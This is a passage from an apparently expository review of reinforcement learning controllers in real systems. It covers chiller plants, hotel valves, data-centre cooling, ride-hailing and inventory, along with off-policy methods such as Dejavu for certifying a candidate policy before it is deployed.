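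The chain could not build a reliable simulator of its demand, so the algorithm learned by occasionally trying a different discount, at most one step away from the current best. Five Shanghai hotels, chosen at random from ten candidates, used the system from March to June 2015. The researchers compared each one with a weighted combination of hotels drawn from 271 others in the city. Revenue per available room rose by an average of 11.80 per cent, which was statistically significant. Room rates and occupancy also rose, but neither increase was statistically significant. The trial involved real guests but was limited to five hotels in one city over four months.

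At DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, a conventional algorithm matches passengers with drivers every two seconds. Reinforcement learning estimates how much a driver can expect to earn later from each location, and the matching algorithm takes this into account. The algorithm has a built-in rule that a driver can't take two orders at once, so an error in the learned estimate can send a driver to the wrong district but can't assign them two orders at once.

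DiDi tested the system for two weeks in five cities by switching between the old and new versions every three hours. Switching a whole city at once prevents drivers under the two versions from competing for the same passengers, although each period begins with drivers where the previous version left them. Average driver income across the five cities, weighted by the number of calls, rose by 1.34 per cent, but in one of the smaller cities it fell by 0.74 per cent. After full deployment, a comparison with other cities gave an estimated improvement of 5.3 per cent in the company's main performance measure. This estimate is less certain because DiDi did not randomly choose which cities received the system.

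DeepStock, the inventory system that Alibaba uses for its Tmall shopping site, learns a target stock level $\hat S$ for each product and orders

$$\max\{\hat S-\text{stock on hand and already ordered},\ 0\}.$$

In the training objective, reducing the share of days out of stock by one percentage point is worth about as much as reducing storage time by two days. Stockouts are therefore penalized rather than constrained, so the system can accept more of them in exchange for shorter storage. By October 2025, DeepStock managed more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

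In a pilot in July 2024, DeepStock cut average storage time by 9.53 days and the share of days out of stock by 0.83 percentage points, but Alibaba had hand-picked the products. For the full rollout in April 2025, the company compared the real results with a simulation of the old policy. Storage time was one to two days shorter than in the simulation, and products ran out just as often. Rawat considers the source valuable industrial evidence, but notes that it is a preprint with some details withheld and no independent audit of its figures.

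Simulating an old inventory policy is easier than simulating a new bidding policy, because most customers don't know or care how much stock is in a warehouse. The main exception is when a product sells out. Sales records don't include the customers who would have bought it, so a simulation based only on past sales would underestimate demand on those days.

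## Learned limits in working buildings

A chiller's pipes clog, its sensors drift, and nobody may ever have written down exactly what the building requires. Only a long trial on working equipment exposes all of these problems. However, a new controller in a building doesn't face the added difficulty of a rival bidder who might change strategy in response to it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such trials, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-control systems. Their controller, BCOOLER, operated chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of a large building. The chillers work like big refrigerators and pass the heat to cooling towers outside. The baseline policy at each site was Trane's existing controller, a fixed set of rules for when to switch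 equipment on and which temperatures to aim for.

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER learned a model from plant data. Learning on live equipment had some precedent. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reported that an agent with little prior knowledge could safely regulate a data centre's server floor after a few hours of exploration.

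### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps. It tried to minimize energy use within 83 limits, which the team had drawn up with Trane and the building managers. Of these, 59 applied to the settings themselves, so BCOOLER could guarantee them by never proposing a setting that broke one. The other 24 applied to future sensor readings, which also depend on the weather and on how the plant responds.

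BCOOLER predicted those readings with an ensemble of ten neural networks. The networks had the same structure but started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders. Given the measurements and a candidate set of settings, each network predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 sensors that had limits would reach in that time. The team retrained the networks every day.

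For an upper limit $u$ on a sensor, BCOOLER kept an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\mu_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a)\le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. In the trials, $\alpha$ was 1. Each decision took four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that meet all 59 limits on settings.
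2. Predict the energy use and the 24 sensor values for each combination.
3. Discard every combination that fails the test above for any sensor.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E$, where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and spread of the energy predictions.

In 5 per cent of decisions, BCOOLER explored instead, drawing a combination at random but favouring those with a low $\mu_E-\alpha\sigma_E$. These settings might save a lot of energy, but the networks' predictions for them differed, so trying them produced useful data.

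In an invented example, the chilled water must stay at or below 7.0 °C for the next 15 minutes, and four candidates remain after the first step:

| Candidate | Highest water temperature | Average plus spread | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 ± 0.1 °C | 6.4 °C | 410 ± 5 kW |
| B | 6.8 ± 0.1 °C | 6.9 °C | 380 ± 10 kW |
| C | 6.7 ± 0.5 °C | 7.2 °C | 350 ± 30 kW |
| D | 6.6 ± 0.2 °C | 6.8 °C | 375 ± 30 kW |

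BCOOLER rejects C because the networks' predictions for it differ too much, even though C's predicted temperature is lower than B's. The cautious energy estimates for A, B and D are 415, 390 and 405 kW, so BCOOLER normally chooses B. When exploring, it uses the optimistic estimates of 405, 370 and 345 kW, which make D the most likely choice.

The test has the same form as SafeAPT's and, with $\alpha=1$, gives only modest protection. If prediction errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, an action that barely passed would have a 16 per cent chance of breaking the limit. Like SPiDR's penalty, the spread can miss a mistake that all the models share. A search through 100,000 candidates also tends to select ones whose predictions are wrong, as happened with the food baskets and the power grid.

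The thresholds were given, and only the predictor was learned. The predictor served as a simulator, so its errors count as part of the sim-to-real gap.

### Savings and violations at two sites

One site was a university, where the plant cooled several buildings. The other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the old controller running on alternate days. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's decisions.

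Alternating days does not guarantee equal conditions, so the team also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. In an invented example, the new controller uses 180 kW in mild hours and 380 kW in hot ones, while the old one uses 200 and 400 kW. The new controller runs for 60 mild hours and 40 hot ones, and the old one for 40 mild and 60 hot. They average 260 and 320 kW overall, an apparent saving of 19 per cent. Within the groups, the savings are 10 per cent in mild hours and 5 per cent in hot ones. Half of all the hours were mild, so the weighted average saving is 7.5 per cent.

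By this method, BCOOLER saved about 9 per cent of the plant's energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Part of the saving came from making the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. Engineers had tuned the old controllers before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger saving at a typical plant. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, probably because it has fewer settings to choose from when equipment is near full capacity. The trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons, and the saving might have been smaller over a whole summer.

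Savings also grew during the trial. More training data could explain this, but so could software fixes or the cooler autumn weather, and the trial was too short to separate their effects.

In one trial, for which the team published results for each limit, BCOOLER met the 24 sensor limits most of the time and broke them about as often as the old controller did. This is good evidence that changing the controller did not make compliance much worse. The managers accepted occasional violations, and the team found it could not guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits.

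The old controller also stayed in place as a backup and took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Trane then had to switch BCOOLER back on by hand. The violation rate was therefore measured with this backup in place. Luo and colleagues say occupants stayed as comfortable as before, but they base this on the managers' limits, not on reports from occupants.

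### A model that ignored the controls

The old controller's data covered less than a year, and many of its settings never changed. If a plant always chills its water to 6 °C, its records can't show what would happen at 7 °C. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, and their predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all.

An ordinary accuracy test could not detect this, because the settings hardly varied in the test data either. The fault was serious for control because BCOOLER chose between settings by comparing their predicted effects, and a model that does not respond to a setting predicts the same result for every value of that setting.

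The team found the fault with unit tests, which in software engineering are small checks of one behaviour at a time. Engineers first worked out how certain changes should affect the plant, using their own knowledge and carefully selected records. At a load of about 700 kW, for example, two chillers used more energy than one, while at 2,800 kW they used less. To test this, the engineers took a recorded moment with a light load and two chillers running, switched the input to one chiller, and left every other input alone. They then compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one.

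They eventually had a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score}=\text{average of}\ \frac{|\text{predicted change}-\text{expected change}|}{n_r},$$

where $n_r$ is a typical size of change for relationship $r$. Suppose that switching off a chiller should save 40 kW and $n_r$ is 20 kW. A model that ignores the number of chillers predicts no saving and scores 2, while one that predicts a saving of 30 kW scores 0.5. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

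To make the networks' predictions respond better to the settings, the engineers cut the available measurements from 176 to the 50 used in the trials and gave different predictions different inputs. They sometimes accepted a larger ordinary prediction error as a result. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps, which circulate water to the cooling towers, affected energy use. The team then trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

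These tests check a model against what engineers already know. They say little about combinations of settings that nobody has tried.

### Drifting sensors

Each chiller has a thermometer where its cold water leaves, and another thermometer measures the water in the common pipe. When only one chiller runs, the two readings should nearly agree, but at the trial sites they sometimes drifted apart, and in one case a recalibration made them jump. The chillers also lost efficiency as dirt and scale built up, and recovered it as soon as someone cleaned them.

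BCOOLER saved energy by exploiting a difference between two thermometer readings. The water could be no warmer than 7.2 °C at the thermometer in the common pipe, but the chiller's own thermometer read 1.1 °C higher. Setting the chiller to 7.2 °C therefore cooled the water to 6.1 °C by the pipe's thermometer, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 8.3 °C and still meet the limit.

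Whether this was safe depends on which thermometer was right. If the one in the pipe was right, BCOOLER removed a needless margin. If it was reading 1.1 °C too low, the water was actually at 8.3 °C, even though the data would have shown perfect compliance. A limit defined by a sensor reading is only as accurate as the sensor, and a learning controller can exploit the sensor's error without anyone noticing. Recalibration could also suddenly make the learned correction wrong.

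The team found other faults in the data, including sensors stuck on one value and sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limits.

### Limits that nobody had written down

Building managers could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of the rules turned out to be complicated. One had the form

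$$t_1\le\min\Big(h_3,\ 3+\max\Big(h_1,\ \min\Big(l_1,\ l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\Big)\Big)\Big),$$

where $t_1$ is a temperature and the other symbols are measurements or values that a manager chose. To see what such a rule does, suppose that $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, $l_1=10$, $h_1=6$, $l_2=10$, $h_2=30$ and $h_3=12$, all in °C. The inner part then falls from 10 to 6 as the outdoor temperature rises from 10 to 30. At 20 °C outdoors it is 8, so the limit on $t_1$ is 11 °C. At 10 °C outdoors the sum would be 13, but the cap $h_3$ holds the limit at 12 °C.

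Limits that were reasonable separately could also be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a plant might have to run at least two chillers, each needing at least 60 litres of water per second, while keeping the total flow at or below 100. Two chillers need 120, so no setting is allowed. The team discovered conflicts like this when BCOOLER generated no actions. They found limits that were too strict by looking for actions that the old controller took but BCOOLER was not allowed to take. Some sensor limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

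The engineers worked with Trane to relax such limits. This was sensible, but compliance therefore partly reflects changes to the limits as well as better control. Luo and colleagues revised the written rules, but managers who can recognise a violation could in principle label examples, and an algorithm could learn the limit from them, as it did from the scored food baskets.

Some limits also applied over longer periods than the model predicted. To protect the equipment, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote rules by hand to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the learned model.

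### Comfort in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of controlling a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. Model predictive control (MPC) used a model to plan the next 24 hours, carried out the first hour of the plan and then planned again. The reinforcement learning controller planned in the same way but kept adjusting its model and its priorities while it ran. Each controller ran for about a month and worked by changing the thermostat setting.

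Both controllers described the house with the same simple equation:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_m-T}{R_m}+\frac{T_{\text{out}}-T}{R_{\text{out}}}+\dot Q_c+\dot Q_e .$$

The indoor temperature $T$ changes as heat flows between the air and the building's mass (at temperature $T_m$) and between indoors and outdoors. $R_m$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the resistances to those flows, $C$ is the heat capacity, $\dot Q_c$ is the heating, and $\dot Q_e$ is heat from the sun, people and appliances.

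The researchers fitted the reinforcement learning version to data from a month in which the thermostat setting hardly changed, so it had much the same problem as BCOOLER's networks. With 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, its equation gives a heat loss of 12.9 kW before any outside gains, compared with 9.2 kW for the MPC version. Its nightly updates later made the estimated effect of sunlight negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house.

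It saved energy anyway, but the amount depends on how the researchers accounted for comfort:

| Measure | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving, adjusted for the gap between indoors and outdoors | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

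The first row includes any saving a controller made by letting the house get colder, and the second row excludes it. Excluding it removes more than half of the reinforcement learning controller's saving. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant on either measure.

The only firm limit was a minimum thermostat setting of 17 °C. Both controllers weighed discomfort against energy. The MPC system regularly adjusted the weight on discomfort to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10 per cent, while the reinforcement learning controller used a fixed price of $3 for each degree-hour away from the preferred temperature.

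The occupants reported discomfort three times under reinforcement learning. One report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get cold. At the time of the other two, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour, so the controller had met a requirement that didn't match what they wanted. BCOOLER's trials relied on sensor limits and could have missed the same kind of error.

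The comparison was weaker than BCOOLER's. MPC alternated with the ordinary thermostat in the winter of 2022–23, but reinforcement learning ran in early 2025, and its baseline was the thermostat's performance two winters earlier. Changes in the house or its occupants' habits between those winters could have affected the result. After exclusions, each controller had only 23 days of data, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20.9 per cent saving ran from 2.6 to 38.4 per cent.

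Continual learning also risked training the controller on events that never happened, because a network fault could stop a command from reaching the thermostat while the log recorded it as carried out. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data. They estimate that a new house would take six engineer-days with reinforcement learning and nine with MPC, and that even one engineer-day could cost as much as several years of energy savings.

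### Learning on site, without a simulator

In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) try to remove most of that labour with a system that learns on a small computer inside the building. It is designed to set the valves that send chilled water to a hotel's air-conditioning units. Since September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units, recording what it would do while the existing controller still sets the valves, so there are no live results for comfort or energy yet.

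Its first version used a simulator that was learned from the hotels' logs and predicted what would happen next by looking up similar past moments. The existing controller opens a valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms appear together in the logs. On some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. In 26 of 45 units at one hotel, it also got the relationship between valve position and energy use backwards. The team added physical corrections but eventually dropped the simulator.

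The second version learns each night from recorded situations, actions and results. Its training penalizes large departures from the policy already in use, because the logs contain little information about very different actions. The team also set the reward's bonus for using less energy than expected to zero, because the controller could otherwise have scored well by closing the valves and letting the rooms overheat.

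Fixed rules limit how the learned policy can control the valves. One prevents a valve from moving by more than 10 percentage points in five minutes, which restricts the command but doesn't keep the room at the right temperature. The conditions for giving the policy control are also loose. The software can activate a unit after five hours in shadow mode if it predicts a violation rate below 40 per cent, and it withdraws control automatically when the measured rate reaches 60 per cent. The system can write to a valve only if the building's registry also lists that unit as live.

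Shadow operation has already revealed differences between the training data and the building. In the training data, the fans in the smaller units were always on, but in live operation they were off 23 per cent of the time. Ali and colleagues plan a pilot that alternates controllers by day, as the BCOOLER trials did. They calculate that about four weeks of data would be enough to measure a 10 per cent saving to within five percentage points, at 68 per cent confidence. Measuring a 5 per cent saving with the same relative precision would take about four months.

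### Cooling data centres with a simulator

Meta (2022) says it built a simulator because one miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Few operators have a good simulator. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists unreliable simulation environments, limited data and strict safety requirements among the obstacles to improving data centre cooling.

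Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a simulator that calculates temperatures, air pressure and energy use from the building's design, the weather and the servers' power consumption. During training, the simulator starts from recorded conditions and tests different amounts of airflow, and the policy learns to reproduce the best choices. The simulator can test any setting, including those that never varied in the building's records. Engineers can also use it to train a controller for a new data centre that has no records.

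The limits were given rather than learned. The air must stay between 18 and 30 °C with a relative humidity of 13 to 80 per cent, and the cold aisle, where air enters the servers, must not warm up too much. The learned policy sets only the airflow.

In a live pilot that began in 2021, the policy cut supply-fan energy use by an average of 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. It describes no alternating schedule or control group, so it is harder to judge how much of the saving came from the policy. The 20 per cent covers only the fans, while BCOOLER's figures cover a whole chiller plant. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so reducing the airflow by 7 per cent could be enough to produce that saving.

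Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the company has since extended the method to its other air-cooled data centres, but the only savings it quotes are from the pilot. Meta's newest AI data centres mostly use liquid cooling, where the airflow policy would not apply directly.

Simulator-trained controllers have also worked in homes. Mulayim and colleagues found four earlier residential trials of reinforcement learning, totalling 43 days of testing, and three of these used controllers trained in a simulator. The longest, a 30-day trial in a Swiss demonstration building, saved 26 to 32 per cent of heating energy against a measured baseline without reducing comfort. Another reported cost savings of 11 to 21 per cent, but against a simulated baseline, so an error in the simulator could have inflated the result.

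Replaying old records carries a similar risk. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, trained a model on a year of data from the Frontier supercomputer to predict the power used by cooling and other supporting equipment. They built in physical rules, including one that more coolant flow can't reduce predicted power, which protects against the reversed relationships in the hotel simulator. They counted power use above the prediction as waste and found about 85 MWh of it that year. They estimated that small changes to temperatures and flows could recover up to 96 per cent of this waste.

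Jadhav and Liu made none of these changes on the real plant, and the waste they found may be an artefact of the model's errors. The model was off by an average of 0.026 MW on test data. If its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, half of that error, an average of 0.013 MW, would appear as power use above the prediction, even in a plant that wasted nothing. Over the roughly 8,300 hours of data, that adds up to 108 MWh of apparent waste, which is more than they found.

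## Testing a new controller before it acts

The building trials tested each new controller by running it with the old one ready to take over. Where even a brief failure is unacceptable, engineers need evidence about the proposed replacement, called the candidate policy, before it first acts. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Here the data come from the baseline policy's normal operation.

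### Reweighting old runs

In an invented example, a delivery robot chooses twice on each trip whether to drive fast or slowly. The baseline policy chooses "fast" 20 per cent of the time, and the candidate would choose it 40 per cent of the time. The candidate is therefore twice as likely to drive fast and 0.75 times as likely to drive slowly. Multiplying the ratios for the two choices gives the trip's importance weight, which is how many trips of that kind the candidate would make for each one the baseline makes. All the collisions below happened after the second choice.

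| Choices | Baseline trips | Collisions | Weight | Weighted trips | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Fast, slow | 16 | 0 | 1.5 | 24 | 0 |
| Slow, fast | 16 | 2 | 1.5 | 24 | 3 |
| Slow, slow | 64 | 0 | 0.5625 | 36 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 4 | | 100 | 11 |

The baseline controller collided on 4 per cent of its trips. The candidate has never driven the robot, but its estimated collision rate is 11 per cent.

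For longer runs, write $\pi_0$ for the baseline and $\pi_1$ for the candidate. Then

$$J_C(\pi_1;c,p)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w_t\,c_t\Big],\qquad w_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)} .$$

The weight on each cost includes only the choices made up to that point, because later choices can't affect it. The real dynamics $p$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio and the calculation needs no simulator.

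The method needs the probability of every recorded action under both policies, and the baseline must sometimes take each action that the candidate might take. Trane's old controller followed fixed rules, so the method could not have used its records to judge settings that controller never chose. Meta's small random changes to its bids produced the necessary variation. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that the estimates also vary widely when the baseline had a small probability of choosing the recorded action, because dividing by that small probability gives a large weight.

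Long tasks are harder still because the ratios multiply across steps. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each of 50 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of $1.1^{50}\approx117$. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step, the weight is about 0.005.

Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses them 55 and 45 per cent of the time. The policies are nearly the same, and the expected weight is always 1. But after 1,000 steps the median weight is about 0.007 and the variance of the weights is about 21,000. A few runs with very large weights determine almost the whole estimate, and a sample that misses them can make a dangerous candidate look safe.

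### From an estimate to a decision

Because such estimates are unstable, they need a margin of error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to calculate a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return from data collected under other policies. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) used such bounds to decide which policies to deploy. The user chooses the lowest acceptable performance and an error probability $\delta$, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that level is at most $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a small grid, a standard car-control problem and a digital marketing application with real-world data.

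*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also proposed repeating the procedure to keep improving a policy, and put the chance of an error over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the corrected bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, though Thomas points out that the true chance of an error may be lower.

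*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combined resampled data with learned models of the dynamics in search of tighter bounds, but its confidence levels are only approximate, and an inaccurate model can bias the result.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presented a more general framework for limiting undesirable behaviour. Its algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. One example, described by UMass Amherst, predicts university grades from the entrance-exam scores of 43,303 students. Another determines insulin doses for people with diabetes, though Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test that algorithm on real people. According to the Seldonian ML project, the data scientist chooses the definition of safety or fairness, so the constraint is given rather than learned.

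### How Dejavu tests a candidate

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, apply these ideas to policies trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, works as follows:

1. Start with a baseline policy that is known to be safe, or run it and check its cost directly.
2. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and penalizing large departures from it.
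3. Freeze the candidate, so that nothing about it can change during the test.
4. Collect real runs of the baseline and weight their costs as if the candidate had been in control.
5. Update an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost after each batch of runs.
6. Promote the candidate if the bound falls below the cost limit. Otherwise keep collecting data until the test reaches its budget or has little prospect of passing.
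7. Return to step 2 with whichever policy is now the baseline.

The weights must not grow without limit, because one enormous weight could overturn any bound. Dejavu therefore gives each run the score

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(w_t,w_{\max})\,c_t,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps recorded and $w_{\max}$ is about 2.7 in the experiments. If the cap ever takes effect, it makes the candidate look cheaper than it is. In the delivery example, it would cut the weight of the "fast, fast" trips from 4 to 2.7 and lower the estimate from 11 to 8.4 per cent.

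Capping each ratio separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 on each, the estimated collision rate in the same example is 3.5 per cent, lower than the baseline's own rate. Tangri and Calliess prove that a per-step cap of 1 hides all the cost a candidate adds to the baseline's.

### A bound that allows repeated checks

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. If engineers run a standard test at the 5 per cent level five times as data arrive, and stop at the first favourable result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 per cent. Dejavu uses an anytime-valid bound, which stays valid however many times they check.

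The bound comes from an imaginary betting game. Scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the cost limit is 0.2 on this scale. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each run that its score $Y_n$ will be below the limit $m$. The run changes the gambler's capital $K$ to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the stake, chosen from earlier runs only. With a stake of 0.625, a run without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.125, and a run with the maximum cost halves it.

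If the candidate's true average were 0.2 or more, no stake would give the gambler an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the capital would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, engineers can reject the claim that the candidate breaks the limit. In this example, 26 consecutive runs without cost would be enough. For an error level of $\alpha$, the capital must reach $1/\alpha$.

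Dejavu also adds an allowance for costs after the last recorded step, equal to $\gamma^Hc_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=1{,}000$ steps, the allowance is 0.004. In the shortest of the three benchmark tasks, which has 100 steps, it is 36.6, far above the cost limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass. Episodes in that task end after at most 100 steps, which would justify setting the allowance to zero.

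### Dividing the error over endless updates

A company may replace its controller many times, and a 5 per cent risk of a mistake at each update would eventually make a mistake almost certain. Dejavu instead limits the total risk over the system's lifetime. In the experiments, this limit was 7.5 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe.

Each new baseline policy makes a share of the 7.5 per cent available: one half for the first, one sixth for the second, one twelfth for the third and so on. The total never exceeds 7.5 per cent, however many updates there are. Dejavu divides each share between the first test against that baseline and any later ones. When a candidate passes, the error level of its test carries over to the first test against the new baseline.

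This reuse is legitimate because the guarantee concerns the first unsafe promotion. If the promoted candidate is safe, its test cannot have caused a false promotion, and its allowance is still available. If it is unsafe, the system has already failed, and later errors don't matter to the probability that it ever fails. The published formulas give these levels for the first three tests:

| Test | If every candidate passes | If every candidate fails |
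|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| 2 | 2.71% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 3.18% | 0.31% |

After a refusal, engineers can test the next candidate on the runs already collected, which reduces the amount of new real data needed. This is valid only if nobody uses those runs or the result of the failed test to train or choose that candidate. If an engineer learned from a refusal that the robot had been turning too sharply and adjusted the next candidate accordingly, the calculation would be invalid unless the test started again with new runs.

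### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on two robot tasks and a grid puzzle. In one task, a running robot incurred a cost whenever it exceeded 3.21 m/s. In the other, a point-like robot had to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard regions. The puzzle was a 4 × 4 frozen lake with icy tiles to avoid.

The "production" environments that stood in for reality were also simulated. The researchers deliberately made the training simulators optimistic. For example, the running robot's motors were 10 to 30 per cent stronger in production than in training, and an intended move on the lake succeeded only 30 to 40 per cent of the time in production, compared with 50 per cent in training.

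They ran 20 random seeds for each task and compared four methods:

| Method | How it updates the policy | Safety in production | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation and tests each candidate on baseline runs | Within its error allowance | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation with a disagreement penalty and deploys without a test | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
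| The 2015 method | Trains and tests candidates on production data | Safe | Barely improved on the first policy |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | Learns directly in production | Often exceeded the limit | Highest overall |

The comparison between Dejavu and SPiDR is not entirely even. SPiDR trained without production data, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty for each task using trial runs in three production environments. Dejavu didn't need this tuning, but it used about 9.6 million production steps on the running task, 8.7 million on the hazard task and 0.8 million on the lake task.

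Twenty seeds also give only a rough check of a 10 per cent failure allowance. If the true failure rate were 20 per cent, there would still be a 21 per cent chance of two or fewer failures in 20.

Dejavu needs so much data partly because the weighted scores can be far larger than the limit. In the running task, a score could in theory reach 272, while the limit was 5, so even a run without any cost raises the gambler's capital by less than 1 per cent. By Tangri and Calliess's lower bound, a candidate with a true cost of 4 would need at least 2,100 runs on average to pass the first test, but each test could add at most 1,024 runs. Tangri and Calliess name sample efficiency as the method's main limitation.

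### What the guarantee depends on

Tangri and Calliess say that the quality of the simulator affects how much production data Dejavu needs, but not the safety guarantee. This is correct given their assumptions, because the simulator only supplies candidates and the evidence comes from production. A poor simulator mostly wastes time by supplying candidates that fail. In the experiments, the simulated cost limit equalled the production limit. When the simulator was optimistic, a candidate could pass only if it stayed below the limit in training, since one that reached the limit there would exceed it in production.

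The assumptions are demanding, however, and the experiments did not fully meet one of them. The proof requires that the weights never reach their cap. Tangri and Calliess measured how much of the total weight remained after capping, which should be 1. It averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three tasks. Their formula for the largest resulting underestimate of cost, applied as if the same share were missing at every step, gives:

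| Task | Cost limit | Weight remaining | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Hazard regions | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Frozen lake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The real underestimates were probably much smaller, because these figures assume the highest possible cost wherever weight is missing, and more weight is lost later in a run, where discounting makes costs count less. Direct measurements of the deployed policies also showed that they kept within the error allowance. But this evidence is experimental, and the theorem does not strictly cover the runs in which weights reached the cap. An engineer could not fix this by adding 20 to the bound, because the bound has to stay below 5.

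The proof also requires independent runs. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Runs in a building can also be correlated, because a hot afternoon can leave the walls warm the next morning and nobody can reset the building between runs.

The system's dynamics must also stay the same. Runs recorded with a clean chiller cannot be used to bound the cost of operating a clogged one. In a market, the weights correct for the bidder's own choices but not for how rivals would respond once it is deployed. Tangri and Calliess leave systems without resets and systems that change over time to future work.

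Finally, the recorded cost must measure the real requirement. Dejavu bounds $J_C(\pi_1;\hat c,p)$, which, like SPiDR's guarantee, does not account for error in the learned constraint. In the office with the learned limit of 27.5 °C, an afternoon at 27.3 °C breaks the real limit of 27 °C but has no recorded cost. Such afternoons count in the candidate's favour, and collecting more of them tightens the bound on the learned cost without correcting the error in the limit.

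The weighting works for any recorded outcome, though. If the logs included occupants' complaints, engineers could use the same runs to bound the complaint rate and compare that bound with the result for the learned limit.

### Combining simulated trials with a few real ones

Some machines can safely run a new controller in a few supervised trials, which helps because success in simulation alone can be very misleading. *CoRMA* (2026) reports that FORGE, a method for robot assembly, succeeded almost every time in simulation at meshing gears and inserting pegs. On a real robot, it succeeded only 25 per cent of the time with gears and 12.5 per cent with pegs. But a few real trials still leave a lot of uncertainty. *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate is at least 83.2 per cent. Distinguishing a 60 per cent success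 rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each controller.

Prediction-powered inference uses many simulated trials to reduce this uncertainty and a few real ones to correct their bias. Engineers repeat each real trial in the simulator with the same object and starting position. The estimate is

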